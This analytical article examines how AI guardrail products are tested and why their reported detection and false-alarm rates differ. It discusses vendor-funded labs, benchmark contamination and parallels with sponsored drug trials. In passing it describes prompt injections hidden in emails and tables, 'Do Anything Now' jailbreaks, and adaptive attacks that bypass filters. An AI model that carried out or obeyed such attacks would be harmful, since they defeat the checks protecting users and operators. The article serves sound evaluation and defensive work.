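The scoring table covers only threats, and SecureIQLab does not explain in the plan how many points a product would lose for blocking a harmless request. If all 32 scenarios had equal weight and a filter scored 100% for allowing a harmless request and zero for blocking it, a filter that blocked and logged everything would still score 75%. SecureIQLab intends to weight results by risk and relevance to businesses, so the penalty could be larger or smaller.

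A separate score for "operational efficiency" covers installation, reporting and similar matters. The top mark for installation goes to products that support several ways of connecting and run both in the cloud and on a customer's own machines. This requirement may suit large vendors better than start-ups, but because the score is separate, buyers who don't care about these features can ignore it.

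### Disputes, withdrawals and marketing rights

Participating vendors see preliminary results and have two weeks to dispute them. SecureIQLab will rerun tests when a vendor shows that the product was wrongly configured, and it keeps the final say on scores. This review can correct mistakes, but vendors have little reason to report an error in their favour. Suppose mistakes raise half of the scores by five points and lower the other half by five. If vendors get every mistake that lowered a score corrected and don't report the rest, the average published score will be 2.5 points too high.

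A vendor can also ask to withdraw, even after seeing its results. SecureIQLab accepts three grounds: the product is out of scope, it is not yet generally available, or publication would not serve the public interest. A bad score is not a valid ground, though the third ground gives the laboratory a good deal of discretion. The final report would still list withdrawn products as "Participant, not tested" or "Tested, not published", so readers would know when a result had been withheld. AV-Comparatives, a laboratory that certifies security products, publicly lists only the products that pass its 2026 test of attack detection on company computers, and gives the vendors of the others private feedback. Nine products passed, but the list does not show how many failed.

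SecureIQLab's earlier comparison of 12 cloud firewalls gives an idea of how winners use the marketing rights they buy. Palo Alto Networks' *SECUREIQLAB REPORT* advertises a score of 99.07% against an average of 64.55% and includes the line "We crushed the next closest vendor by nearly 20 points!" The laboratory's press release gives the top score as 98.5%, perhaps because the two figures cover different parts of the test.

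SecureIQLab was due to publish its guardrail results on 20 July 2026 but does not appear to have done so by early December. It had reserved the right to move its dates, for example to give vendors time to repair vulnerabilities, so the delay does not necessarily mean that anything went wrong. Buyers therefore have the laboratory's figures for F5 and, as far as public results show, none for the other 17 candidates.

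### NSS Labs' programme

NSS Labs, also based in Austin, began its own guardrail programme in March 2026. Its earlier product tests had led to lawsuits with vendors. The programme started with two white papers for buyers, which NSS Labs (2026) developed with Amazon Web Services (AWS), F5 and Microsoft. All three companies sell guardrails that such a programme could test. The second paper, which F5 republished as *Evaluating enterprise AI security*, has two authors from NSS Labs and five named contributors: two from F5, two from AWS and one from Microsoft.

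Much of the paper's advice is sound. Buyers should ask vendors to disclose their test methods, the limits of their coverage and how many false alarms come with a given level of detection. They should distrust filters that rely on keywords alone, and ask for figures from real use over a meaningful period. The paper also advises buyers to demand independent testing before they buy and repeatedly afterwards, which would bring work to NSS Labs. It treats resistance to testing as a sign that a vendor is immature, though vendors can have legitimate reasons to refuse.

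The vendors present their role as public-spirited. In F5's *Setting the standard* (2026), Ian Lauth, a marketing director, calls the work "Not a vendor pitch, but a practitioner framework". Knowles (2026), in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*, reports that Microsoft's contributor describes it as "vendor-agnostic guidance". The framework does not rank products, and the contributors may well have improved it, since they see how large companies use AI.

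They may also have influenced what NSS Labs will measure. The second white paper lists seven areas for buyers to examine, from hostile inputs to integration with other systems. The test methodology NSS Labs published on 28 April has eight dimensions: the same seven, in slightly different words, and performance. A vendor that helps decide which capabilities matter can affect a test without seeing any of the attacks. But NSS Labs also invited any security vendor or business to comment on the draft, and kept the April version open for feedback until 15 May.

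The methodology addresses a weakness in the sellers' own comparisons. According to NSS Labs, vendors do not get "full visibility into test cases in advance", so they cannot simply add the whole test to a block list. However, outsiders cannot check the hidden prompts for mislabelled or duplicate items, and have to trust the laboratory.

NSS Labs also does not aim to declare a single winner, so as many as eight vendors could each advertise first place in one of its eight dimensions. It tests each product on the capabilities described in the vendor's public documentation, so a specialist injection detector should not lose points for failing to filter hate speech. But this rule also gives vendors some control over what is tested, because a company could remove a weak feature from its documentation.

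Keysight Technologies, a maker of test equipment, is the programme's lead partner and helps develop and run the tests. In NSS Labs' announcement on 23 March, a Keysight executive said the company could "help shape how AI security is measured". The announcement does not mention any payment. Keysight would gain if the method became an industry standard, whichever guardrail scored best, so its interest differs from that of a guardrail seller.

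By early December 2026, NSS Labs did not appear to have published results for any guardrail. Its work on other products suggests what such results might look like. *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* announces a 2026 test of a cloud security service on recommended or default settings, and NSS Labs offers that report as a free download.

### How the source of money can affect a test

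Someone other than the readers has to pay for a free report. NSS Labs sells testing services to security vendors and to the businesses that buy their products, and SecureIQLab earns money from commissions and marketing rights. These sources of income put different pressures on the laboratories.

| Source of money | What the payer gets | Likely pressure on the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's fee before the test | A test of its product | Keep the vendor as a customer |
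| Vendor's licence fee after the test | The right to advertise a result | Produce results worth advertising |
| Partner's money or equipment | Publicity and a say in the method | Favour methods that suit the partner |
| Buyer's subscription | Access to the results | Keep results behind a paywall and cover what large subscribers use |

Of the ways to fund testing, vendor fees are the easiest to criticise. A vendor that dislikes one laboratory's methods can hire another next time, so laboratories may compete to please vendors. Even if a laboratory were completely honest, its published results would make products look better than they are if vendors released only the good ones.

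The licence fee creates a less obvious problem, since a laboratory that is neutral between vendors can still earn more from an easy test. Suppose it tests 18 products and charges $20,000 for the right to advertise a result, and vendors pay only if they score above 90%. The laboratory earns $80,000 if it uses hard attacks and four products pass that mark, but $240,000 if it uses easier attacks and 12 pass. With the easier test, buyers would see 12 products advertised with scores above 90% instead of four.

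A laboratory may also have an incentive to give some products low scores, because a vendor might pay more for a clear victory than for one of 12 similar scores. Palo Alto Networks could boast of a lead of nearly 20 points only because its rivals did badly. According to SecureIQLab, scores in the firewall test ranged from 36.3% to 98.5%, and the comparative report gives results by vendor. The low scores are fairly good evidence that this laboratory doesn't flatter everyone to sell licences.

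Analyst firms sell similar rights, and some help vendors with the advertising. KuppingerCole (2025) gives vendors in its rankings a guide to promoting their position. The guide suggests running targeted campaigns and having employees share the news on social media. A firm that sells these rights has a reason to write reports that vendors will want to quote.

A laboratory's partners may influence its choice of tests more than they influence the scores. A company that supplies testing equipment has a reason to prefer tests that need it, such as those with heavy simulated traffic. Those tests might be what large buyers need, but a small company with one chatbot would learn more from a careful count of false alarms.

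Funding a laboratory through buyers' subscriptions serves buyers' interests best, because subscribers want to know about failures before they sign a contract. But it is hard to collect enough money this way, since one subscriber can pass the findings to others who haven't paid. A laboratory that restricts its reports to prevent this also keeps them from academics who might find mistakes. The laboratory would still need vendors' cooperation to test products that aren't on open sale. Large subscribers would probably have the most say in what it tested, so smaller companies might find little about the products they can afford.

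### The laboratories' reply

Laboratories answer that published rules and disclosure limit these pressures. John Hawes, AMTSO's chief operating officer, said in SecureIQLab's announcement of the firewall results that "every detail of this methodology is published," that all the vendors faced identical conditions and that anyone could examine the process. Under AMTSO's standard, SecureIQLab also had to promise to treat all products fairly, to disclose its funding and any material conflicts of interest, and to warn participants about known imbalances in the test. The laboratory may charge vendors for taking part, but may not add a fee for being a test subject.

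Laboratories also publish findings that vendors would not want advertised. In 2025 NSS Labs compared seven business firewalls and found ways to get attacks past products from Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet. Both companies released updates to fix the flaws, according to NSS Labs' *Cyber Assessment Firm Identifies Evasion Vulnerabilities in Enterprise Firewall Products*, and the fixes made their customers safer regardless of who had paid for the test.

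AMTSO's rules make SecureIQLab's comparison easier to judge than most tests run by sellers. Readers can see which products are candidates, how attacks are scored and the terms for withdrawal before the results are known. But the rules deal mainly with procedure, and a laboratory can follow all of them while using attacks that are too easy. SecureIQLab also leaves the details of its guardrail scenarios out of the public plan and asks readers to contact it for them.

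The AMTSO page *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) gives the guardrail test the number TP193, but SecureIQLab mistakenly signed its plan with TP158, the number of its firewall test. The error doesn't affect the method, but it suggests that nobody checked the document very closely.

The handling of F5 raises a more serious question about disclosure. SecureIQLab states in its plan, dated 4 March 2026, that it has no known conflicts "related to the selection of vendors". That wording does not cover conflicts in testing or scoring. F5 dates the report on its commissioned test to 19 March, so the two companies were almost certainly working together when SecureIQLab listed F5 among the 18 candidates. The plan does not mention the commission. SecureIQLab may consider it immaterial, or may intend to disclose it with the results.

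Commissioning the earlier test could help F5 even if SecureIQLab scores every product impartially. F5 says that SecureIQLab's evaluations help it to "continually refine" its products, and F5 had its category results about two months before the comparison was due to begin testing on 18 May. That gave it time to fix the weaknesses the first test exposed, which could help its score if the new attacks resemble the old ones. Some of the other 17 candidates may have had the same opportunity, because a vendor can commission a test and never publish the results.

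## Why one product scores so differently from test to test

F5 advertises that its guardrail blocked 98.36% of SecureIQLab's attacks. F5 got the product by buying CalypsoAI, whose guardrail caught 30% of attacks when Palit and Woods first tested it in the summer of 2024. Scores for Amazon's guardrail range even more widely, from 5.7% to at least 95%. This table lists four products' scores in the tests described so far, from each product's highest to its lowest.

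| Product | Test and date | Attacks | Settings | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Wavestone, 2025 | Generated by the program Promptfoo | Default | 95–97% | Not stated |
| | DKnownAI, April 2026 | Eight public collections | Any filter, strength not stated | 87.2% | 10.2% |
| | Sendín, June 2026 | Dutch prompts | Default or near-default | 32.7% | 6.9% |
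| | GuardionAI, March 2026 | 30 categories, some over several turns | "Medium to medium-high", injection and jailbreak filters only | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| Azure | Wavestone, 2025 | As above | Default | 95–97% | Not stated |
| | DKnownAI, April 2026 | As above | Prompt Shields, plus any severity above zero | 83.9% | 14.5% |
| | Sendín, June 2026 | As above | Default or near-default | 63.8% | 10.9% |
| | Palit and Woods, summer 2024 | Own prompts and the Deepset collection | Prompt Shields only | 36–48% | 0–7% |
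| | GuardionAI, March 2026 | As above | Prompt Shields only | 27.9% | 2.4% |
| Lakera Guard | Waibl and colleagues, 2026 | Jailbreaks | Default, the strictest level | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| | DKnownAI, April 2026 | As above | Two highest confidence levels | 95.3% | 12.7% |
| | Palit and Woods, summer 2024 | As above | Not stated | 50–71% | 1–14% |
| CalypsoAI, now F5 | F5, March 2026 | 19,679 attacks in ten categories | Not on F5's public pages | 98.4% | Not on F5's public pages |
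| | Palit and Woods, summer 2024 | As above | Not stated | 30–44% | 7–10% |

### Differences that nobody can separate

Any two rows for the same product differ in more than one respect. Amazon's scores of 87.2% and 5.7% come from tests published about a month apart, so a change in the product is unlikely to explain the gap. The DKnownAI testers counted a block if any of six filters triggered, including those for hate, insults and sexual content, while GuardionAI switched on only the filters for injections and jailbreaks. The tests also differed in their attacks and strictness.

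Strictness accounts for a little over half of the gap, according to the rough bell-curve estimate from the section on settings. If Amazon's product separated attacks from harmless prompts as well as it did in the DKnownAI test, but ran at GuardionAI's false positive rate of 0.3%, it would catch about 37% of attacks. The rest of the gap could come from the filters, the attacks or the harmless prompts, and the published figures can't separate their effects. None of the four tests reports which tier of Amazon's content filters it used. In a post on its security blog, AWS tells customers to select the Standard tier, which requires them to enable processing across regions.

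Wavestone's high scores may partly reflect refusals by the chatbot used in its test. Each prompt passed through an input filter, then Google's Gemma 2 model, then an output filter. If the test counted an attack as blocked whenever no harmful answer came out, the model's own refusals raised every filter's score. The model in Unit 42's test refused 109 of 123 jailbreaks with the input filters off. With a model like that, a filter that caught only 60% of the remaining attacks would appear to block about 95% of all attacks. Wavestone does not say how many attacks the filters themselves blocked.

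Between CalypsoAI's two tests, the owner, the attacks and the tester all changed, and after 18 months the software probably had too. The Edinburgh results show how much the mix of attacks could matter. Without the applications' standing instructions, the CalypsoAI product caught about 63% of the prompts from Garak, which were mainly jailbreaks and encoded text. It caught 5% of those from HouYi and none of those from PromptMap, a third program that writes injections. A test made up entirely of Garak prompts would have doubled its score. F5's customers may have a much better product than CalypsoAI's had in 2024, but the two figures cannot show how much better.

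### One filter, two kinds of attack

A tester can measure how much the attacks affect a score by changing only the attacks. Mozilla.ai did this in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, where it ran free injection detectors on instructions hidden in emails and then on instructions hidden in tables, with the same harmless prompts both times.

| Detector | Recall on emails | Recall on tables |
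|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 96% | 94% |
| Sentinel | 82% | 2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 58% | 4% |
| Harm Guard | 46% | 9% |

Sentinel had the highest F1 of the ten detectors on emails, just ahead of PIGuard, but came close to last on tables. A seller who tested Sentinel only on emails could truthfully have reported that it ranked first, and a customer whose agent reads spreadsheets would have bought a filter that misses almost every attack. Amazon's drop from 87% to 6% looks less strange given that a change in the attacks alone moved one detector by 80 percentage points.

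### What counts as harmful

Part of the variation comes from disagreement over labels. The DKnownAI testers rejected the original label on 166 of their 1,018 prompts, or about one in six. A guardrail that agreed with them on every prompt would have a recall of only 83.7% under the original labels.

Different public collections also give some near-identical prompts opposite labels. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, combined 16 collections to test the detector sold by their employer, Constellation Network. They check for these conflicts and call them the most common data-quality problem of their kind when testers combine public benchmarks. A detector that treats both prompts in a pair alike must get one wrong, so its maximum score depends on how many such pairs the tester has found and relabelled.

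Some disagreements over labels have no single right answer because the label depends on where the product is used. A question about the lethal dose of a painkiller is routine in a hospital's chatbot and alarming in one for teenagers. Kang and colleagues dealt with this by taking their labels from the safety policies of eight separate fields, but most of the tests in the table apply one set of labels to everything.

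Testers who agree on the labels can still convert a product's output differently. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages, converts Azure's severity levels and Lakera's confidence levels to a scale from 0 to 1. Lakera's third level becomes 0.5, and Azure's severity of 3 becomes 0.429. A tester who then blocked everything from 0.5 upwards would count Lakera's third level as a block, but not Azure's severities from 1 to 3. Under the DKnownAI rule, those Azure severities count as blocks and Lakera's third level does not. Switching from the DKnownAI rule to the 0.5 cutoff would therefore make Lakera look stricter and Azure more lenient, though neither product had changed.

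### Easy and confusing harmless prompts

False positive rates vary as much as recall, and a free detector from the company Deepset gives an unusually clear view of why. (Deepset also published the prompt collection that Palit and Woods used.) Anyone can download the detector, so its maker cannot silently update a copy that a tester already has. Three testers appear to have used the same model:

- In the undated *AgentShield Benchmark*, it wrongly flagged about 37% of the prompts in a set designed to provoke false alarms.
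- On Mozilla.ai's harmless prompts, drawn at random from a public collection, the published precision and recall imply a rate of about 56%.
- In a 13-language test by Alice, another seller of guardrails, the rate was 77%. Alice includes what it calls "triggering benign" prompts, which are harmless but look suspicious.

Unless the testers used different thresholds, most of the spread must come from the harmless prompts. The *AgentShield Benchmark* also reports that Lakera Guard caught 97.6% of prompt injections but let through only 58.5% of the harmless prompts used to test for false alarms. The percentages are consistent with Lakera flagging 27 of just 65 harmless prompts. With a set that small, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way.

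Google's free filter ShieldGemma has even more contradictory results. *TRACE* (2026), which tests guardrails on the prompts, reasoning and answers of reasoning models, finds "severe over-refusal behavior" across the ShieldGemma series. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that the smallest ShieldGemma model blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries and only 1.3% of harmless clinical ones. A hospital that read only the first paper would have rejected a filter that did very well on medical queries. The second result is more relevant to a hospital because it comes from medical queries, though it may not carry over to every hospital's questions.

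### Language

Amazon's 32.7% came from Dutch prompts, and Sendín advises companies to test guardrails in the languages they will use them in. But the Dutch test has no matching English set, so it can't show how much of the low score is due to the language.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper that presents a guardrail of that name, includes separate sets of English and Russian injections.

| Model | Recall, English injections | Recall, Russian injections |
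|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 85% | 87% |
| Meta Llama Guard 3 8B | 71% | 60% |
| Meta Llama Guard 3 1B | 68% | 64% |
| Meta Llama Guard 4 12B | 66% | 53% |

The three Meta models all did worse in Russian, by 4 to 14 percentage points. NVIDIA's did slightly better, so the Russian attacks were probably not just harder for every model. The drops are modest, and much smaller than the differences between kinds of attack in the same paper, where Llama Guard 3 8B caught 43% of the requests in a third collection, S-Eval. So language alone is unlikely to explain why Amazon's product caught only a third of the Dutch attacks.

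### Prompts that products may have seen before

Classifiers learn from labelled examples, and public attack collections are an obvious source. If a vendor trains on a collection that a tester later uses, the score partly measures memory. Palit and Woods suspected this of the Deepset prompts. Lakera's separation between attacks and harmless prompts was 1.6 on the researchers' own prompts and 3.0 on Deepset's, which fits the suspicion but doesn't prove it. A different threshold can't explain the rise, but it could also occur if Deepset's prompts were simpler.

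Outsiders can rarely check whether a product was trained on the test prompts, because vendors do not publish their training data, but developers can check their own. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* discloses an overlap with training data of at least 27.1% for the Russian injections, 21.3% for the prompts of a widely used collection called Aegis 2.0, and 3.2% for another called ToxicChat. The paper also attaches a leak warning to the Nemotron model's scores on Aegis 2.0. If a product catches every attack it was trained on and 70% of the others, an overlap of 21.3% raises its recall from 70% to about 76%.

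Leaving the exact training prompts out of a test removes only part of the advantage. NeuralTrust, which sells guardrails, openly states that it tested two of its models on held-out splits of their own training data, meaning prompts that it set aside from the collections it trained on. Prompts from one collection usually share an author, a format and a set of tricks, so the test prompts resemble the training prompts more closely than a stranger's attack would.

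Goehausen and Sousa use the same kind of split for their main result, an F1 of about 98.6%. About 73% of their prompts are attacks, so a filter that flagged everything would score 84.4%. They also retrain the detector 16 times, each time leaving out a different one of the 16 collections and testing on it. The detector did far worse than average on ilion-bench, which they attribute to that collection's role-playing structure.

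### Simple classifiers that match large guardrails

In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), Zizzo, Cornacchia and eight colleagues, all at IBM, examined how much the public collections can reveal about a guardrail. They trained four simple classifiers on 18 collections and compared them with 11 existing defences, first on prompts set aside from the same collections and then on nine collections the classifiers had never seen. The false positive rates below follow from the published precision and recall.

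| Detector | Familiar collections: recall / false positive rate | New collections: recall / false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (small language model, trained by the researchers) | 96.3% / 0.4% | 91.0% / 2.9% |
| Random forest (word counts, trained by the researchers) | 61.8% / 0.1% | 39.6% / under 0.1% |
| IBM Granite Guardian 3.0 | 91.6% / 1.9% | 94.4% / 5.2% |
| Meta Llama Guard 2 | 73.3% / 0.8% | 49.7% / 2.2% |

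("Familiar" describes the researchers' own classifiers. Nobody outside Meta knows which of these collections Llama Guard 2 had seen.)

DeBERTa, which uses at most about half a gigabyte of memory, beat IBM's own much larger guardrail on the familiar collections. The two performed equally well on the new ones, where DeBERTa caught slightly fewer attacks but raised fewer false alarms. The bell-curve estimate of separation was 3.2 for both. IBM had no commercial reason to publish this result, which makes it more believable.

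Zizzo and colleagues suggest that public collections may cover the variety of real attacks well enough, in which case buyers can save a lot of money by using small classifiers. Alternatively, they suggest, large guardrails may handle truly new attacks better, and the public collections are too narrow to show it. The random forest's result favours the second explanation. The random forest uses only which words a prompt contains, not their order, yet it caught 62% of the attacks in the familiar collections with about six false alarms in 9,543 harmless prompts. Many of these attacks must therefore be recognisable from their vocabulary, and an attacker who knows that can choose other words.

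Even the nine new collections include familiar material, such as well-known jailbreaks that tell a chatbot to "Do Anything Now", and they contain only 376 attacks in total. A classifier that handles them has shown that it can generalize from one public collection to another, which is easier than generalizing to real attackers.

The study's figures for Azure, based on a preview version of Microsoft's jailbreak detector from October 2023, contain a mistake. The researchers report recall of 58.5% on the familiar collections, 58.5% on the new ones and 26.4% on the two combined, which is arithmetically impossible. The reported accuracy fits only the new collections, so somebody probably copied that row into the wrong table. The combined figure implies a recall of about 20% on the familiar collections. If that is right, one team testing one version of the product found that it caught about 20%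 of the attacks in one group of public collections and 59% in another.

### How far scores fall on unseen attacks

The sharpest drop comes from a later study that included attacks from outside the public benchmarks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten downloadable guardrails from six developers, including Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba, on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its score fell from 91.0% on the prompts from public benchmarks to 33.8% on the new ones.

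The drop barely shows in the overall score because most of the prompts were public. Scores of 91.0% on public prompts and 33.8% on new ones average 85.3% only if about a tenth of the prompts, or roughly 144, were new. With that many prompts, the margin of error on the lower score is about eight percentage points, so chance cannot explain a fall of 57 points. If half the prompts had been new, the same model would have scored about 62%.

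Young suspects that the public prompts were in the training data. The new prompts may also have been harder, and the drop in score alone can't show how much each explanation contributed. Finding out would take new prompts as difficult as the old ones, for example by having the same people write both sets and publish only one. Qwen3Guard-8B's 91.0% on the public prompts was a poor guide to how it would do on Young's new ones, where it scored 33.8%. But the lower score doesn't show how the whole Qwen3Guard family would do on other new tests, since one of its models came first in Waibl and colleagues' content moderation test in 2026.

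Goehausen and Sousa, Zizzo and colleagues, and Young all tested on what they called new data, and the drops they found range from a few percentage points to 57. The size of the drop seems to depend on how new the data really were. A held-out split is the easiest test, an unseen public collection is harder, and attacks that have never been public are the hardest.

### Products that change without notice

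A vendor can replace the classifier behind an online service without telling its customers. Palit and Woods looked for the update schedules of nine proprietary products and found only Lakera's, which was daily. At that pace, Lakera could have updated its product about 600 times between the Edinburgh test and the DKnownAI paper. The rise in Lakera's score from 50% to 95% may therefore reflect real improvement, though the two tests also used different attacks. A vendor could also train an update on prompts that testers have sent to its service.

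Testers can record the date and version number, as Zizzo and colleagues did for Azure, but the version number may identify only the interface and not the classifier behind it. Sending a fixed set of old prompts with every new test is a more reliable check. If the score on the old prompts stays the same while the score on the new ones falls, the new prompts are probably the cause. Repeating a test without such a check can leave the cause of a change unclear, as it did with Lakera's gain between Waibl and colleagues' two runs.

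### Attackers who adapt

Testing a guardrail on a fixed set of prompts overstates its protection against attackers who change their approach when blocked. Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* makes this argument and reports that the company has yet to see a guardrail that its adaptive testing cannot bypass. Mindgard sells attack testing, so it benefits when buyers distrust fixed benchmarks. It also gives no bypass rates, and a guardrail that is bypassed after 10,000 attempts is much more useful than one that is bypassed after three. CSO Online's *AI models more vulnerable than claimed when faced with iterative attacks* (2026) reports that Cisco similarly found that chatbot models did significantly worse under multi-turn attacks than on single prompts. Cisco also sells a product for the problem, and its study does not measure how much worse guardrails do under such attacks.

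## What other industries learned from tests paid for by sellers

There are too few guardrail tests, and they differ in too many ways, for anyone to work out how much of a seller's lead comes from its interest in winning. In medicine, researchers can compare results by who paid, because drug companies, universities and governments have often run trials comparing the same drugs. Security testing and AI leaderboards have produced more disputes than measurements of sellers' influence, but the disputes concern problems that guardrail testers also face.

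### Drugs that beat each other in a circle

In 1996, researchers at Eli Lilly reported that the company's antipsychotic olanzapine had done better than Janssen's risperidone on some measures. Janssen criticised the study's methods the next day and then announced its own trial, according to Psychiatric Times' *Olanzapine Versus Risperidone Rematch*. The first results, presented in 1998, favoured risperidone.

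Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, checked how common this was. They collected 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotics directly, 33 of them funded by companies. In the abstracts of 30 sponsored trials, they replaced the drugs' names with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B" and removed the doses. Two doctors who did not know who had paid then rated which drug each abstract favoured. The doctors agreed every time, and 27 of the 30 abstracts (90%) favoured the sponsor's drug. If each side had had an even chance, the sponsor's drug would have won 27 or more times out of 30 in only about one of every 240,000 attempts.

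Trials comparing olanzapine with risperidone reached opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer had paid. A better drug could explain one company's winning record, but not this reversal, since olanzapine can't be both better and worse than risperidone for the same patients.

The 90% figure is based on what the abstracts concluded, which may differ from what happened to the patients. The conference reports were also a haphazard sample, taken from events that members of the team had attended. Without those reports, the figure was still 90%, as the sponsor's drug won in 19 of the 21 peer-reviewed abstracts.

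### The rival's dose

Two members of the team, who knew who the sponsors were, also read the full reports to look for anything that might have favored the sponsor's drug. Their findings on doses are the closest parallel to the problem of a vendor choosing the settings for a rival's filter.

| Drug | Doses that other evidence supported | What some rivals' trials did | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
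| Risperidone | 4–8 mg a day, with later advice favouring 4 mg | Allowed up to 12 mg, or excluded 4 mg | More side effects affecting movement, no extra benefit |
| Olanzapine | 20 mg as the most effective dose | Stopped at 15 mg | Weaker treatment |
| Clozapine, in patients whom other drugs had not helped | Up to 600 mg, or even 900 mg | Averaged under 400 mg | Weaker treatment |

Testing a rival drug at too high a dose causes more side effects, much as setting a rival's filter too strictly causes more false alarms. Too low a dose makes the drug less effective, as a lenient setting lets more attacks through. In either case, the tester can report every figure correctly and still make the rival look worse than it would if used properly.

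Following the manufacturer's instructions does not always solve the problem. Many trials took their dose range from the package insert. For risperidone, this often meant allowing 10 or 12 mg, while trials by its manufacturer, Janssen, used 2 to 6 mg. A guardrail tester who runs Lakera at its very strict default is in a similar position.

Doctors have to raise the dose of risperidone in steps but can start olanzapine at full strength, so olanzapine has longer to work in a short trial. A guardrail that needs a few weeks of adjustment to a customer's traffic would be at a similar disadvantage if a tester judged it on the first day.

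Heres and colleagues suggest asking the competitor for a suitable dose range and schedule, since a manufacturer knows its own drug best. They also stress that most of the biases they found were subtle, that they saw no attempt to mislead, and that nobody had proved these choices changed the results. Proving it would require repeating a trial with only the suspect feature changed.

### How large is the effect?

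The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable efficacy results (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies were favourable on each measure, about 64% of the sponsored ones would report favourable results and 67% would reach favourable conclusions.

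The flaws that reviewers usually check for in trials do not explain the difference. The sponsored studies were no worse at randomly assigning patients to treatments and were better at blinding (hiding from patients or doctors who gets which treatment). However, their conclusions matched their results less often. The DKnownAI paper had a similar mismatch, claiming a "superior ability" based on one extra prompt.

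These ratios could overstate bias, because a company may choose to pay for trials of its best drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this by comparing trials of the same pair of drugs under different funders. For example, Wyeth alone paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

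Oostrom found that, across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49% more effective relative to the other treatments in the trial when its own manufacturer was involved. The figure was 83% when the analysis used only the differences between one company's trials and another's, and 39% for pairs of drugs with at least one trial free of company sponsorship. The 83% figure is more relevant to guardrails because most guardrail comparisons come from companies with opposing interests.

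Oostrom's results give little support to the idea that doses are the main cause. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same pair of drugs used similar doses and similar patients. The trial design features she could measure explained about 4% of the effect, although the margin of error allows for as much as 45%. Her data would also miss some subtler choices, such as how fast doctors raised a dose.

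Selective publication explained far more of the effect. Companies tended to publish the trials in which their drug did well. She estimated from registry records that about four trials had taken place for every one in her data. If the missing trials resembled the unpublished ones she could find, including them all would remove about 90% of the effect. Under a more cautious assumption, it would remove about 50%. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance.

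Other researchers have found no effect of sponsorship on measured outcomes, even for antipsychotics, the drugs Heres and colleagues studied. *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs in schizophrenia biased?* reports that in blinded trials the average advantage of the sponsor's drug was 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.04. In open trials, where people knew who was getting which drug, the advantage was 0.27, but the interval was wide and included zero. Oostrom's estimate for antipsychotics alone, based on a small part of her sample, does not differ significantly from zero either.

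These results are compatible with the 90%. An abstract can favour the sponsor's drug by emphasising the outcomes where it did well, even if the two drugs relieved symptoms equally. Heres and colleagues found abstracts that gave full statistics for a side effect on which the sponsor's drug looked good but none for side effects on which it looked bad.

Earlier reviewers had found that head-to-head trials of statins, which lower cholesterol, tended to favour the sponsor's drug. Naci, Dias and Ades (2014), in *Industry sponsorship bias in research findings*, combined 183 trials and accounted for the drug and dose in each. After this adjustment, the average difference between company-funded and other trials was 1.77 mg/dL of cholesterol, well within the margin of error. They concluded that real differences between statins at particular doses explained the earlier pattern. So the measurements were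 probably sound, and a blood test leaves less room for judgement than a psychiatrist's rating of symptoms. But a company could still make its own statin look better by comparing a strong dose of it with a weak dose of a rival's.

Several other studies are too small to settle much:

- *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* found positive main results in 85% of industry-funded trials and 67% of the others. Among trials against another active treatment, the gap was 85% to 71% and could easily be due to chance.
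- In cardiovascular trials, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no link between industry funding and the size of the effect, but only 12% of the trials had no industry funding.
- The nearest study to guardrails in one respect is *Industry sponsorship bias in randomized controlled trials of digital cognitive behavioral therapy*, because the product, a treatment for insomnia, is software. It found no significant link either, in a sample of 28.

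### NSS Labs in court

Security companies have fought over tests more openly than drug companies have. In 2016 CrowdStrike, which sells software that protects company computers, hired NSS Labs to test its product Falcon privately. It ended the arrangement over the quality of the tests, which, for example, had classed legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious. NSS Labs then obtained Falcon through a reseller and included it in a public comparison. CrowdStrike sued on 10 February 2017, as SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results* recounts. On 13 February the court refused to block publication, and the next day NSS Labs published its results, including a poor grade for Falcon.

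The dispute ended in May 2019 with a confidential settlement. NSS Labs retracted the result, apologised and admitted that Falcon "was not properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled", according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019). An admission made under a settlement is weaker evidence than a court's finding, but the mistake is plausible. A tester who left Check Point's guardrail in detection-only mode would make much the same mistake. NSS Labs had no rival product to promote, and the disputed score stood for more than two years.

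In September 2018 NSS Labs filed its own suit against CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO, the standards body whose rules SecureIQLab's guardrail plan follows. It accused them of conspiring to avoid independent tests. According to TechTarget, NSS Labs alleged that the vendors' licences prevented it from legally buying products for public testing. It also objected to a draft AMTSO standard that would require testers to tell vendors in advance how they would test, which it compared to handing out the answers. CrowdStrike called the suit baseless, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike responds to NSS Labs lawsuit over product testing*.

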